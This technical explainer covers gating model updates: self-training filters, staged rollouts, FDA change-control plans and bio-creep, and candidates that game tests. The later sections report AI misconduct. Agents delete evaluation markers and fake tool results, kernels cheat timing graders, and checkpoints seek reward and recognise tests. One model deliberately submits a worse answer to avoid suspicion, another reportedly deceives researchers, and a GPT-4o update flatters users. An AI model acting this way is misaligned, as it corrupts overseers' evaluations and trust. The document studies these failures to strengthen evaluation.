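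A *data filter* discards bad examples before a candidate model trains on them, while a gate decides whether the candidate replaces the current model. Even if the filter works perfectly, the candidate can still be worse than the current model, for example because training on correct algebra solutions made it worse at geometry.

### Five systems and their filters

The earliest of these systems, *STaR* (2022), uses problems with known answers. The model writes a step-by-step solution to each problem, and the system keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, the system shows it the answer and has it write a solution that leads there. The filter works poorly on yes-or-no questions because a guess is right half the time, so many bad solutions get through.

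In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model score its own answers, without an answer key, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Over three rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers.

When a judge stops improving, its feedback stops getting better and the model learns to exploit its mistakes, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). For instance, once a judge gives nearly every answer top marks, its scores no longer show which answers are better. Judges also tend to give long answers higher scores. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, has the model grade its own judgements and trains it on those grades too, but there is still no outside check.

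SPIN, the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), trains each version of a model to distinguish human-written answers from its predecessor's. "Self-play" refers to this training, not to a match that decides which version to keep. The training stops improving the model once its answers match the human ones, so the human data limits how much SPIN can improve it.

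*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no problems or answers written by humans. A model proposes coding tasks and solves them, and running the code shows whether a task is valid and what its answer is. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own mathematics questions. No program checks the answers, so the method takes the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

| System | What is checked | Who or what checks it | Can this check refuse a worse successor? |
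|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Whether a solution reaches the right answer | An answer key | No |
| Self-rewarding models | Which answers are better | The model itself | No |
| SPIN | How the model's answers differ from human ones | The model, using human-written answers | No |
| Absolute Zero | Whether a task runs and the answer is right | Python | No |
| R-Zero | How far ten answers to a question agree | The model itself, by vote | No, and its algorithm has no other test |

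Researchers can still compare the versions afterwards and publish the best, as the ELF OpenGo team did with its networks. But by then, any bad version has produced training data for the next one.

### R-Zero's decline

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers to a question agree. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question if the most common answer appears three to seven times, and treats that answer as correct when it trains the Solver.

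This filter helps. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general tests. But it throws out the questions on which the Solver agrees with itself most, and those are probably the ones it labels most reliably. The questions also get harder each round. When GPT-4o checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, it found that 79%, then 69%, then 63% of the labels were right. Gemini, checking a different sample, gave the lower figures in brackets below, next to each model's average mathematics score:

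| Round | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 (71%) | 39.2 (69%) | 48.1 (71%) |
| 2 | 27.2 (53%) | 39.2 (55%) | 48.4 (56%) |
| 3 | 25.1 (51%) | 37.0 (52%) | 49.1 (49%) |
| 4 | 25.2 (44%) | 38.3 (45%) | 46.5 (42%) |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and every model eventually declined, though all three finished well above where they started.

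Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were right and the largest when only 49% were. However, the smallest model lost just 0.2 points in round two. Its first clear fall came in round three, when about half its labels were right, and the other two models also fell when about half or fewer of their labels were right. Wrong labels may therefore matter more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They also suspect that a model trained only on its own output loses variety. They didn't test this directly, but removing a penalty for repetitive questions lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points.

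The keep-if-better rule would have rejected the fourth 4B model and avoided a drop of about 2.5 points. It would have required questions with known answers only for testing, although R-Zero is designed to work without such questions. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about a thousand questions, according to the earlier estimate for paired tests.

Later work has mostly improved the training data instead. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger some human-written examples and selects questions of medium difficulty. Decline isn't inevitable. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), label accuracy rose over three rounds, and the image-and-text model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving in its fifth round.

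### Letting failed tasks into the training data

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the filter matters in a loop like Absolute Zero's. A single 4B model writes a Python function and an input as the proposer, then predicts the output as the solver. The filter, an execution check, runs each program twice and admits the task to the training pool only if the program works and gives the same output both times.

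They also varied the rewards. The solver made 16 attempts at each task and was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts, whether or not they were right. The proposer received a larger reward for tasks the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. To remove ambiguity about the right answer, they repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language whose programs always produce a single integer.

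| Execution check | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy | Invented-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
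| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The solver learned with the check on, even when its only reward was for agreeing with itself, but every Python run collapsed when the check was off.

The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns the maximum reward. Within about 200 steps, their answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. This happened sooner when the proposer was judged by the real output, perhaps because it then wrote cleaner tasks that made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output can vary from run to run, so even a correct prediction might not match.

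Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough to ensure it without such a filter. The first claim fits all three combinations they ran with the filter on. The second is too strong, because in the invented language the solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting score without the filter. Those scores come from 150 test items, which gives a standard error of about four points, so the small differences between them are uncertain. The falls to 38% and 18% are much too large to come from the choice of test items.

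The group then admitted some failed tasks, using the solver rewarded for agreement and the proposer judged by its own claims. When each failed task had a 5% chance of being admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 points, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the chance was 20%, but only 0.4% when it was 40%.

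Even that collapse did not show up in a broader average across a mixture of tests, where the 40% run scored 32.9%, slightly above its starting score of 31.3%. A gate that compared only these two averages would have accepted a model that had lost the skill it was being trained on.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed tasks. About 350 steps later, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the filter stayed strict throughout. Some of this gap may be chance variation between runs, since the run that admitted 5% of failed tasks from the start did fine.

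Strict filtering prevented collapse, but late in the run fewer than 1% of proposed tasks qualified for the pool. The solver stopped improving once it had learned what it could from the tasks already stored.

### SEAL

A system can also judge training data by its effect on the model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a *self-edit*. The system trains a copy of the model on the list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. For each of 50 passages, it tries five self-edits and trains the model to write self-edits more like the best one.

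Training directly on a passage raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of SEAL. Implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave about the same accuracy (46.3%). Each round of SEAL takes 750 trial updates and about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

SEAL tests the updated model, but it uses the result to teach the model to write better self-edits, not to decide whether to keep the update. The test questions cover only the new passage, so an edit that damages other knowledge loses no reward. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits for eight passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse.

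*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL. If an update lowers accuracy on earlier passages by more than a set limit, the gate shrinks the change to the weights until the loss is within the limit. It rejects the update if even a tenth of the change exceeds the limit. With a limit of seven points, the gate accepted 43 updates unchanged, shrank 41 and rejected none. After eight updates, accuracy averaged about five points above the original model's.

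Shrinking an update is a useful alternative to rejecting it, but these results can't show how much forgetting the gate prevented, because Hoy and Celik report no run without the gate. The test was also very small. At the second update, there was only one earlier passage to check, and if it had about five questions, as SEAL's passages did, getting one more question wrong would exceed the limit.

### Gains without any training

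Test scores for the finished model are also noisy. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise by repeatedly evaluating an 8B model that had not been self-trained, in the same way as its self-trained versions. Any gain or loss in the unchanged model's scores must be an artefact of measurement.

With one answer per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn six of 200 problems and lose nine. Most of these apparent changes came from the server handling many requests at once, which can change a model's answer even when it always picks the likeliest next token. With 128 answers per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn none and lose one.

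A popular measure of new ability did no better. It counts the problems that the old model never solved in a fixed number of attempts and the new one solved at least once. By this measure, the untrained model gained 7 of 25 competition problems, or 28%. The average over 110 such comparisons was 17.6%. Self-trained models scored between 17% and 36%.

Xu and colleagues then pooled 1,408 attempts by the untrained model at each problem and compared every trained model with that record. The untrained model had solved 22 of the problems five times or fewer. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of these, while self-training improved results on at most two. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was within the noise. In these short runs of three rounds, self-training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes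 solve.

On 1,163 problems chosen to include many borderline cases, a STaR run raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the trained model failed 106 problems it had solved before. Training on majority answers caused 88 such losses, and the untrained model typically had eight by chance. A more typical set of problems would show fewer losses, but over half of the losses in this set were larger than any change the untrained model showed.

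### What testing the finished model adds

One method Xu and colleagues tested rewarded the model for matching its own majority answer. On competition mathematics, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, just before the final collapse, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the model agreed with itself more often. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. Even a short test of the model would have revealed the failure, which was not visible in the training labels.

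A test can also detect differences between models that a filter cannot. Three runs of training on majority answers used the same method, problems and budget, and differed only in their random seed. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A test could have accepted the first model and rejected the other two.

A gate that rejects bad successor models can't make up for bad training data. In the Python experiments by Pu and colleagues, a gate could have blocked the collapsed models, but it was the execution check on the training data that allowed accuracy to rise from 14% to about 70%. A loop needs the filter to produce good candidates and the gate to stop a bad one from generating the next round's data. None of these studies ran the same loop with and without a model gate, so the gate's effect on the final model is unknown.

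The people running the gate should also compare the incumbent with itself, to learn how often the gate accepts a model that hasn't changed. A few comparisons aren't enough. For one measure, Xu and colleagues found that estimates of the noise were unreliable with four evaluations of the untrained model and stabilized only with nine.

A limit on answer length can also make a model look worse than it is. The model trained on a stronger model's solutions copied the stronger model's long-winded style, and a fixed limit cut off 65% of its answers. This made the most effective training method look like the most destructive. Many cut-off answers can therefore mean either that a model has collapsed or that it needs a higher limit, and reading a few of them should show which.

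## Replacing a model that people already use

Test scores leave out much of what happens when a candidate replaces a model that people depend on. Users react to the new model's answers, other software relies on the format of its output, and its decisions affect the data that arrives later. Teams often replace such models in stages, each bringing the candidate closer to real use while the incumbent stays ready to take over.

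### Offline validation in TensorFlow Extended

TensorFlow Extended (TFX) is Google's open-source software for building machine learning pipelines. Its Evaluator component tests each new model on stored data and "blesses" those that pass, and a standard pipeline installs only blessed models. In the setup shown in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the Evaluator tests each candidate against the most recently blessed model.

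The team chooses the measures and how far each may change. With TensorFlow, the team can limit the change in absolute terms, relative to the baseline, or both. The two limits can lead to different decisions. If the share of wrongly blocked payments rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the absolute change is only 0.1 percentage points, but twice as many customers have a payment refused by mistake.

The first run has no baseline, so the Evaluator ignores these limits, and only a fixed minimum score can stop a bad model. The minimum also matters later, because small permitted losses against the last blessed model can add up.

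### From shadow running to a randomized comparison

Stored data may differ from what the live system receives. Suppose a model is trained on complete purchase histories, but the live system updates those histories only overnight. The model would perform well offline but worse in use.

In *shadow running*, the candidate receives a copy of each live request and answers it, but users see only the incumbent's answer. The team learns whether the candidate crashes, whether it is fast enough at busy times, and how often it disagrees with the incumbent. It doesn't learn how users would respond to the candidate's answers.

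The next stage sends perhaps 1% of users to the candidate. If the service handles 10 million requests a day, the candidate answers 100,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would occur about ten times on the first day, so the team would have a good chance of noticing it. A fault that affects one request in a million would have only about a 10% chance of occurring that day, but it would occur about ten times a day after full release.

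This stage is good for finding serious faults but poor for measuring small gains, especially if the first users are employees or volunteers. A *randomized comparison* assigns users to the two versions by chance over the same period, so that holidays and news events affect both groups alike. It needs many users, and it loses the advantage of paired testing because each user normally sees only one version. If 5% of users click on a recommendation from the incumbent, detecting a rise to 5.05% takes nearly 2.4 million users per group. A test of that size has a 5% chance of accepting an equally good candidate and an 80% chance of accepting the better one.

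Even a comparison of that size can mislead if it runs only briefly. People may click on new recommendations because they are new, and a two-week test can't show whether they will still be using the service six months later.

### A recommender that learns from its own choices

A recommender's past decisions determine which evidence exists about its successor. Consider an invented video service that recommends a comedy 99% of the time and a documentary 1% of the time, choosing at random:

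| | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5% |
| Documentaries | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

Suppose an offline test measures the share of recorded clicks that went to videos the candidate would have recommended. A candidate that always recommends comedies matches 98% of the clicks, and one that always recommends documentaries matches under 2%. The first scores far higher, although the second would get more clicks. If the next model trains on the same records, it may show documentaries even less often, leaving its own successor with less evidence about them.

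The team can correct for this by dividing each kind's clicks by the probability of showing it. This gives an estimate of 5,000 clicks per 100,000 views for comedies and 8,000 for documentaries. But the documentary estimate is based on only 80 clicks and has a standard error of about 860. If the incumbent had never shown documentaries, no correction could recover their click rate.

A randomized comparison measures the click rates directly, but it can miss a slower effect if both versions train on the pooled records. During the test, a candidate that never recommends unfamiliar videos can still learn about them from the incumbent's users, but it loses that source of information once it replaces the incumbent.

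A medical test can affect which diseases doctors find, and so the diagnoses used to judge its replacement. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses a blood test for early cancer, where a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months counts as the right answer. Patients and doctors probably investigate less after a negative result. If a candidate detects a cancer that the incumbent missed, its answer may look like a false alarm because nobody investigated.

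### Rolling back

If the new version does badly, a *rollback* returns users to the old one. The team has to keep the old version ready and make sure it can still read the current data. Ideally, the team also decides in advance which measurements will trigger the switch. A rollback can't reverse decisions the bad version made, and that version's records may still enter the next model's training data.

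Withdrawing a model can leave the acceptance test with the wrong baseline. In TFX, the latest blessed model is the latest to pass the offline test, which isn't always the one in use. If a team withdraws a blessed model but doesn't change its status, the next candidate is compared with the withdrawn model.

### The legal rule for medical software

Most companies can choose their own stages for replacing a model, but in the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Filing a submission for each such change is slow for software that could improve every month.

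Since December 2022, the law has provided another route, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the U.S. Code requires no further submission for changes that follow it. The current guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects.

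An earlier version of this FDA guidance, from December 2024, asks manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria in advance and to keep test data away from the people developing the model. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install that version. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The guidance also asks how the manufacturer will monitor the device after an update and whether it has a rollback plan.

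In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets these conditions can go into use. If it can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to market the device for that purpose, because the plan contained no test of such predictions.

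The guidance itself isn't binding, but the plan has legal force once authorized. Departing from it can make the device illegal to sell.

Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. By law, the predicate must be a version that the FDA reviewed. A version that the manufacturer later changed under a plan does not qualify unless the FDA clears it in a new submission.

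Regulators are still developing the rules. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators finalized principles for such plans in August 2026. The same month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

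### Bio-creep

The FDA's comparison with the original device addresses a problem known in drug trials as *bio-creep*. Researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior" to an existing one, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first.

Feng and colleagues simulated the same process in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy people whom the software correctly clears. A candidate was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. They compared six policies:

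- **Fixed** keeps the original version.
- **Blind** accepts every candidate.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the incumbent.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the original.
- **BAC** tests each candidate against every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so it can test more leniently after real progress.

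The table shows sensitivity in four of their simulations, each run 50 times. The first two columns give the final version's score, and the last two give the average over the run.

| Policy | Candidates keep getting worse (final) | Candidates improve and decline in turn (final) | Retraining on more data (average) | Every candidate much better (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
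| Blind | – | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the incumbent on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Under Reset, the final version missed 73 more of every 1,000 sick patients than the original did. More test data wouldn't have prevented this, because each candidate's true performance was within the margin.

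Baseline, which tests only against the original version, prevented most of that decline but failed in the second simulation. After the software had improved, Baseline allowed it to lose much of the gain because it was still better than the weak original. Reset did best in that simulation, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR.

The FDA's two comparisons combine Reset and Baseline, which is safer than using either alone but still allows a device to lose earlier gains. Suppose a device improves from 70% to 80% sensitivity, and the plan allows a five-point loss in each comparison. The device could fall to 65% in small steps and pass both comparisons every time. Comparing it with every approved version, as BAC does, would stop the decline at 75%, apart from measurement error. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks how manufacturers will compare a new version with "previously validated versions", so a plan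 could include this check.

The last two columns show how much improvement was lost because updates were rejected or delayed. When the developer kept retraining on more data, sensitivity averaged 92.2% if every update went straight into use, but only 82.5% under BAC. By the end, every policy that allowed updates had reached at least 95%, so the loss came from delay. Feng and colleagues conclude that their stricter policies don't substantially reduce the ability to approve good updates. That is fair if BAC is compared with Reset, which averaged only 1.5 points more. But patients would have been better off during this run with no test at all, although nobody can know in advance that every update will be good.

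When every candidate was much better than the incumbent, BAC approved about four versions and Blind approved 19. BABR did only slightly better than BAC, even though it was designed for this case.

If an error limit were set as a share of all approvals, a manufacturer could exploit it by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable as a replacement for the other. The switches would add harmless approvals, allowing more bad ones within the limit. BABR therefore counts only versions that prove better than the previous benchmark. Such manipulation is plausible, since Feng and colleagues note that companies have changed medical products to keep prices high or make competitors' comparisons harder.

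Neither policy can limit errors indefinitely without greatly slowing progress. Wu and colleagues, who cite this work as a precursor to their own error budget, note the same loss of approval power. BAC avoids this loss by releasing its budget as old tests leave the window, but this lets errors accumulate over many windows. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

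The guarantees also assume that the patients stay much the same. In another simulation, candidates were worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times. BAC accepted some of them, and sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the unchanged original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of the earlier methods and looks for gates that work when the data change. Changes in patients or equipment are a common reason for updating a model.

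### Updates that users liked too much

No single metric comparable to sensitivity covers everything that a language model used by the public does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began rolling it back three days later. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes supporting harmful ideas.

According to OpenAI's account the following week, offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users in a randomized comparison had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the favourable results over the testers.

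A larger comparison might only have made the company more confident, because if people enjoy flattery, their approval is biased evidence about whether a model serves them well. Training shared this bias, since the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal. OpenAI thought these ratings had probably contributed to the problem. It said afterwards that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

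### When safety results stop a more capable model

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was due in October and was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

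The decision treated safety as a separate requirement that higher capability couldn't offset. This makes sense when a model works alone. People give a more capable model longer tasks, so it can do more damage than the incumbent even if it is just as reliable per action. Suppose both models exceed their instructions once in 10,000 actions. The chance of at least one such error is about 0.2% on a task of 20 actions and nearly 10% on a task of 1,000 actions.

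The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't give the required score or the model's result. Without them, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which stayed in use, would have passed the same tests. It is also hard to know how much such tests reveal, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical", in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders who make the decision also benefit from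 a release, although the board can overrule them.

These levels determine when a model needs safeguards. They don't set a minimum standard for honesty or for staying within a task, where GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly fell short. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

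By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved the safeguards. A release gate could not have prevented this incident, because the model was still being tested. If a model can act on outside systems, its developer also needs a gate before internal testing to decide what the model may access.

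## Candidates that game the test

A candidate can score above its true ability because the test questions happen to suit it. It can also find a way to earn points without doing what the test was meant to measure, which researchers call metric gaming or *reward hacking*. Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't stop gaming.

Suppose the incumbent truly solves 60% of programming tasks and a candidate solves only 58%. But on a tenth of the tasks it can't solve, the candidate still makes the tests pass, for instance by recognising the test input and returning the expected answer. Its measured score will average 62.2%. If each version attempts a separate set of 100 tasks, keep-if-better accepts the candidate about 60% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, it accepts the candidate more than 99% of the time. Using fresh tasks doesn't prevent this if the same trick works on them.

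### The missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example in a side experiment. When the context got long, its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that a set of tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. The developers had the system search for a version of the agent without this fault.

The test detected fake tool calls by having the agent's code add special markers to the record of each real one. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to two points, one for avoiding fake calls and one for using tools every time it called the model. Each agent attempted three tasks.

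Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits without fixing anything. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. A keep-if-better rule would have selected this agent, even after testing it on 3,000 tasks. The system stored every code change, which let the developers trace the score back to the edit.

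The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they saw gaming more often when the code was visible. But hiding the code couldn't prevent this edit, because the detector relied on a record that the agent's own code produced.

### Kernels that are fast only in the test

Another common target is the GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. Kernels are easy to score automatically, since the grader only has to check the output and time the run. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists the tricks that appeared when such a grader supplied the training reward. Some programs called the standard operation they were supposed to replace. Others ran a custom kernel and ignored its result, or defined one and never ran it.

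A kernel can also be correct and fast in the test but useless elsewhere. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with AIDE², Weco AI's system for improving a research agent by rewriting its code. The agents optimized kernels for a timing test that ran each kernel by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of a small language model and two image models, and measured the speed again.

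A speed-up counted as false if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in the timing test but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The starting agent produced false speed-ups in 55% of the 38 combinations of kernel and training code. The rate was 39% for the version from round 47 and 32% for the version from round 85. An agent that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

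The fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 combinations to 12, which is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three combinations, well within the noise. The count also doesn't show whether an agent meant to game the test, since a kernel written in good faith may not carry over either. Intent matters little for a gate's decision, because accepting either kind of kernel would be a mistake.

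AIDE² never used this measure for selection, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which edits lowered the rate. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer solutions that generalize, along with a reminder that the model's score depends on unseen data.

### Training that teaches a model about its grader

Each of the tricks above exploits a particular test. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards outputs that a grader scores highly, can also teach it a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

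Researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task, even dishonestly, and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour. They train the beliefs into the model because a capable model might not believe a prompt that described these preferences, or might recognise it as a test.

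In one task, the model has to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, and measured how often each broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
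| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership described in the documents wanted the opposite. Each figure comes from about 300 samples, so chance can't explain a 78-point gap.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also became more likely over training to follow the grader's preferences on harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, training changed the models' choices much less. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the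 grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit of following the grader, because it earns high rewards in many different environments. For example, if training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one can earn a reward in 1% of attempts, while working out what the grader checks can help in all of them. Adding more kinds of task makes the narrow trick less useful but doesn't affect the general habit.

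More varied test items won't reveal reward-seeking either. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a candidate that optimizes for reward gives the same answers as one that optimizes for the developers' goals, so both get the same score. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent, which is when the developers most need to know what the candidate will do.

### Models that recognise a test

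A gate based on behaviour also depends on the candidate behaving the same way in the test as in use. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that acted on a suspicion that they were being tested. One decided that a grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the leadership's preference instead. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

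These examples show that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please one in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted on the grader's preference without mentioning a grader, and someone who checked only the written reasoning would have missed it.

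A safety gate can accept a less safe model if that model is better at recognising tests. Suppose an incumbent and a candidate both behave perfectly in tests they recognise. The incumbent recognises half of its tests and exceeds its instructions on 4% of other tasks, so its measured rate is 2%. The candidate recognises 90% of its tests and exceeds its instructions on 5% of other tasks, so its measured rate is 0.5%. The candidate would appear four times safer, and running more tests would only increase confidence in that wrong result.

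Comparing copies with opposite beliefs is a better check, because it tests whether behaviour changes with belief instead of trusting the behaviour itself. But it requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. Højmark and colleagues used six fine-tuning runs and about 1,800 samples per coding evaluation to compare one pair of authorities, such as the grader and users, at a single checkpoint.

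### Protecting the evaluator

The most basic defence is to keep the evaluator where a candidate can't change it. This protection has to cover the evidence as well as the scoring code, as the missing markers show. If separate software had recorded the tool calls, the agent would have gained nothing by removing its own markers.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes several such protections for agents that write kernels. The system keeps the reference program's output away from the candidate, because earlier kernels had copied correct answers left in the processor's memory. It also inspects each program before running it and rejects any that alter the timing functions, the reference program or the evaluation code. A rejected program can never become the best version, however fast it is. This inspection can only catch tricks that someone has thought to look for. The agents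 are also told not to cheat, but the system doesn't rely on those instructions.

AIDE² had a gap in this protection. The scoring script for one of its tasks crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch also means that a candidate could change how the system scored it. A candidate with the patch could get a higher grade than an incumbent without it, even if their research was equally good. Under the rules Wu and colleagues propose, a change to the evaluator needs its own justification, and passing the old test doesn't provide one.

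### Hiding the tests

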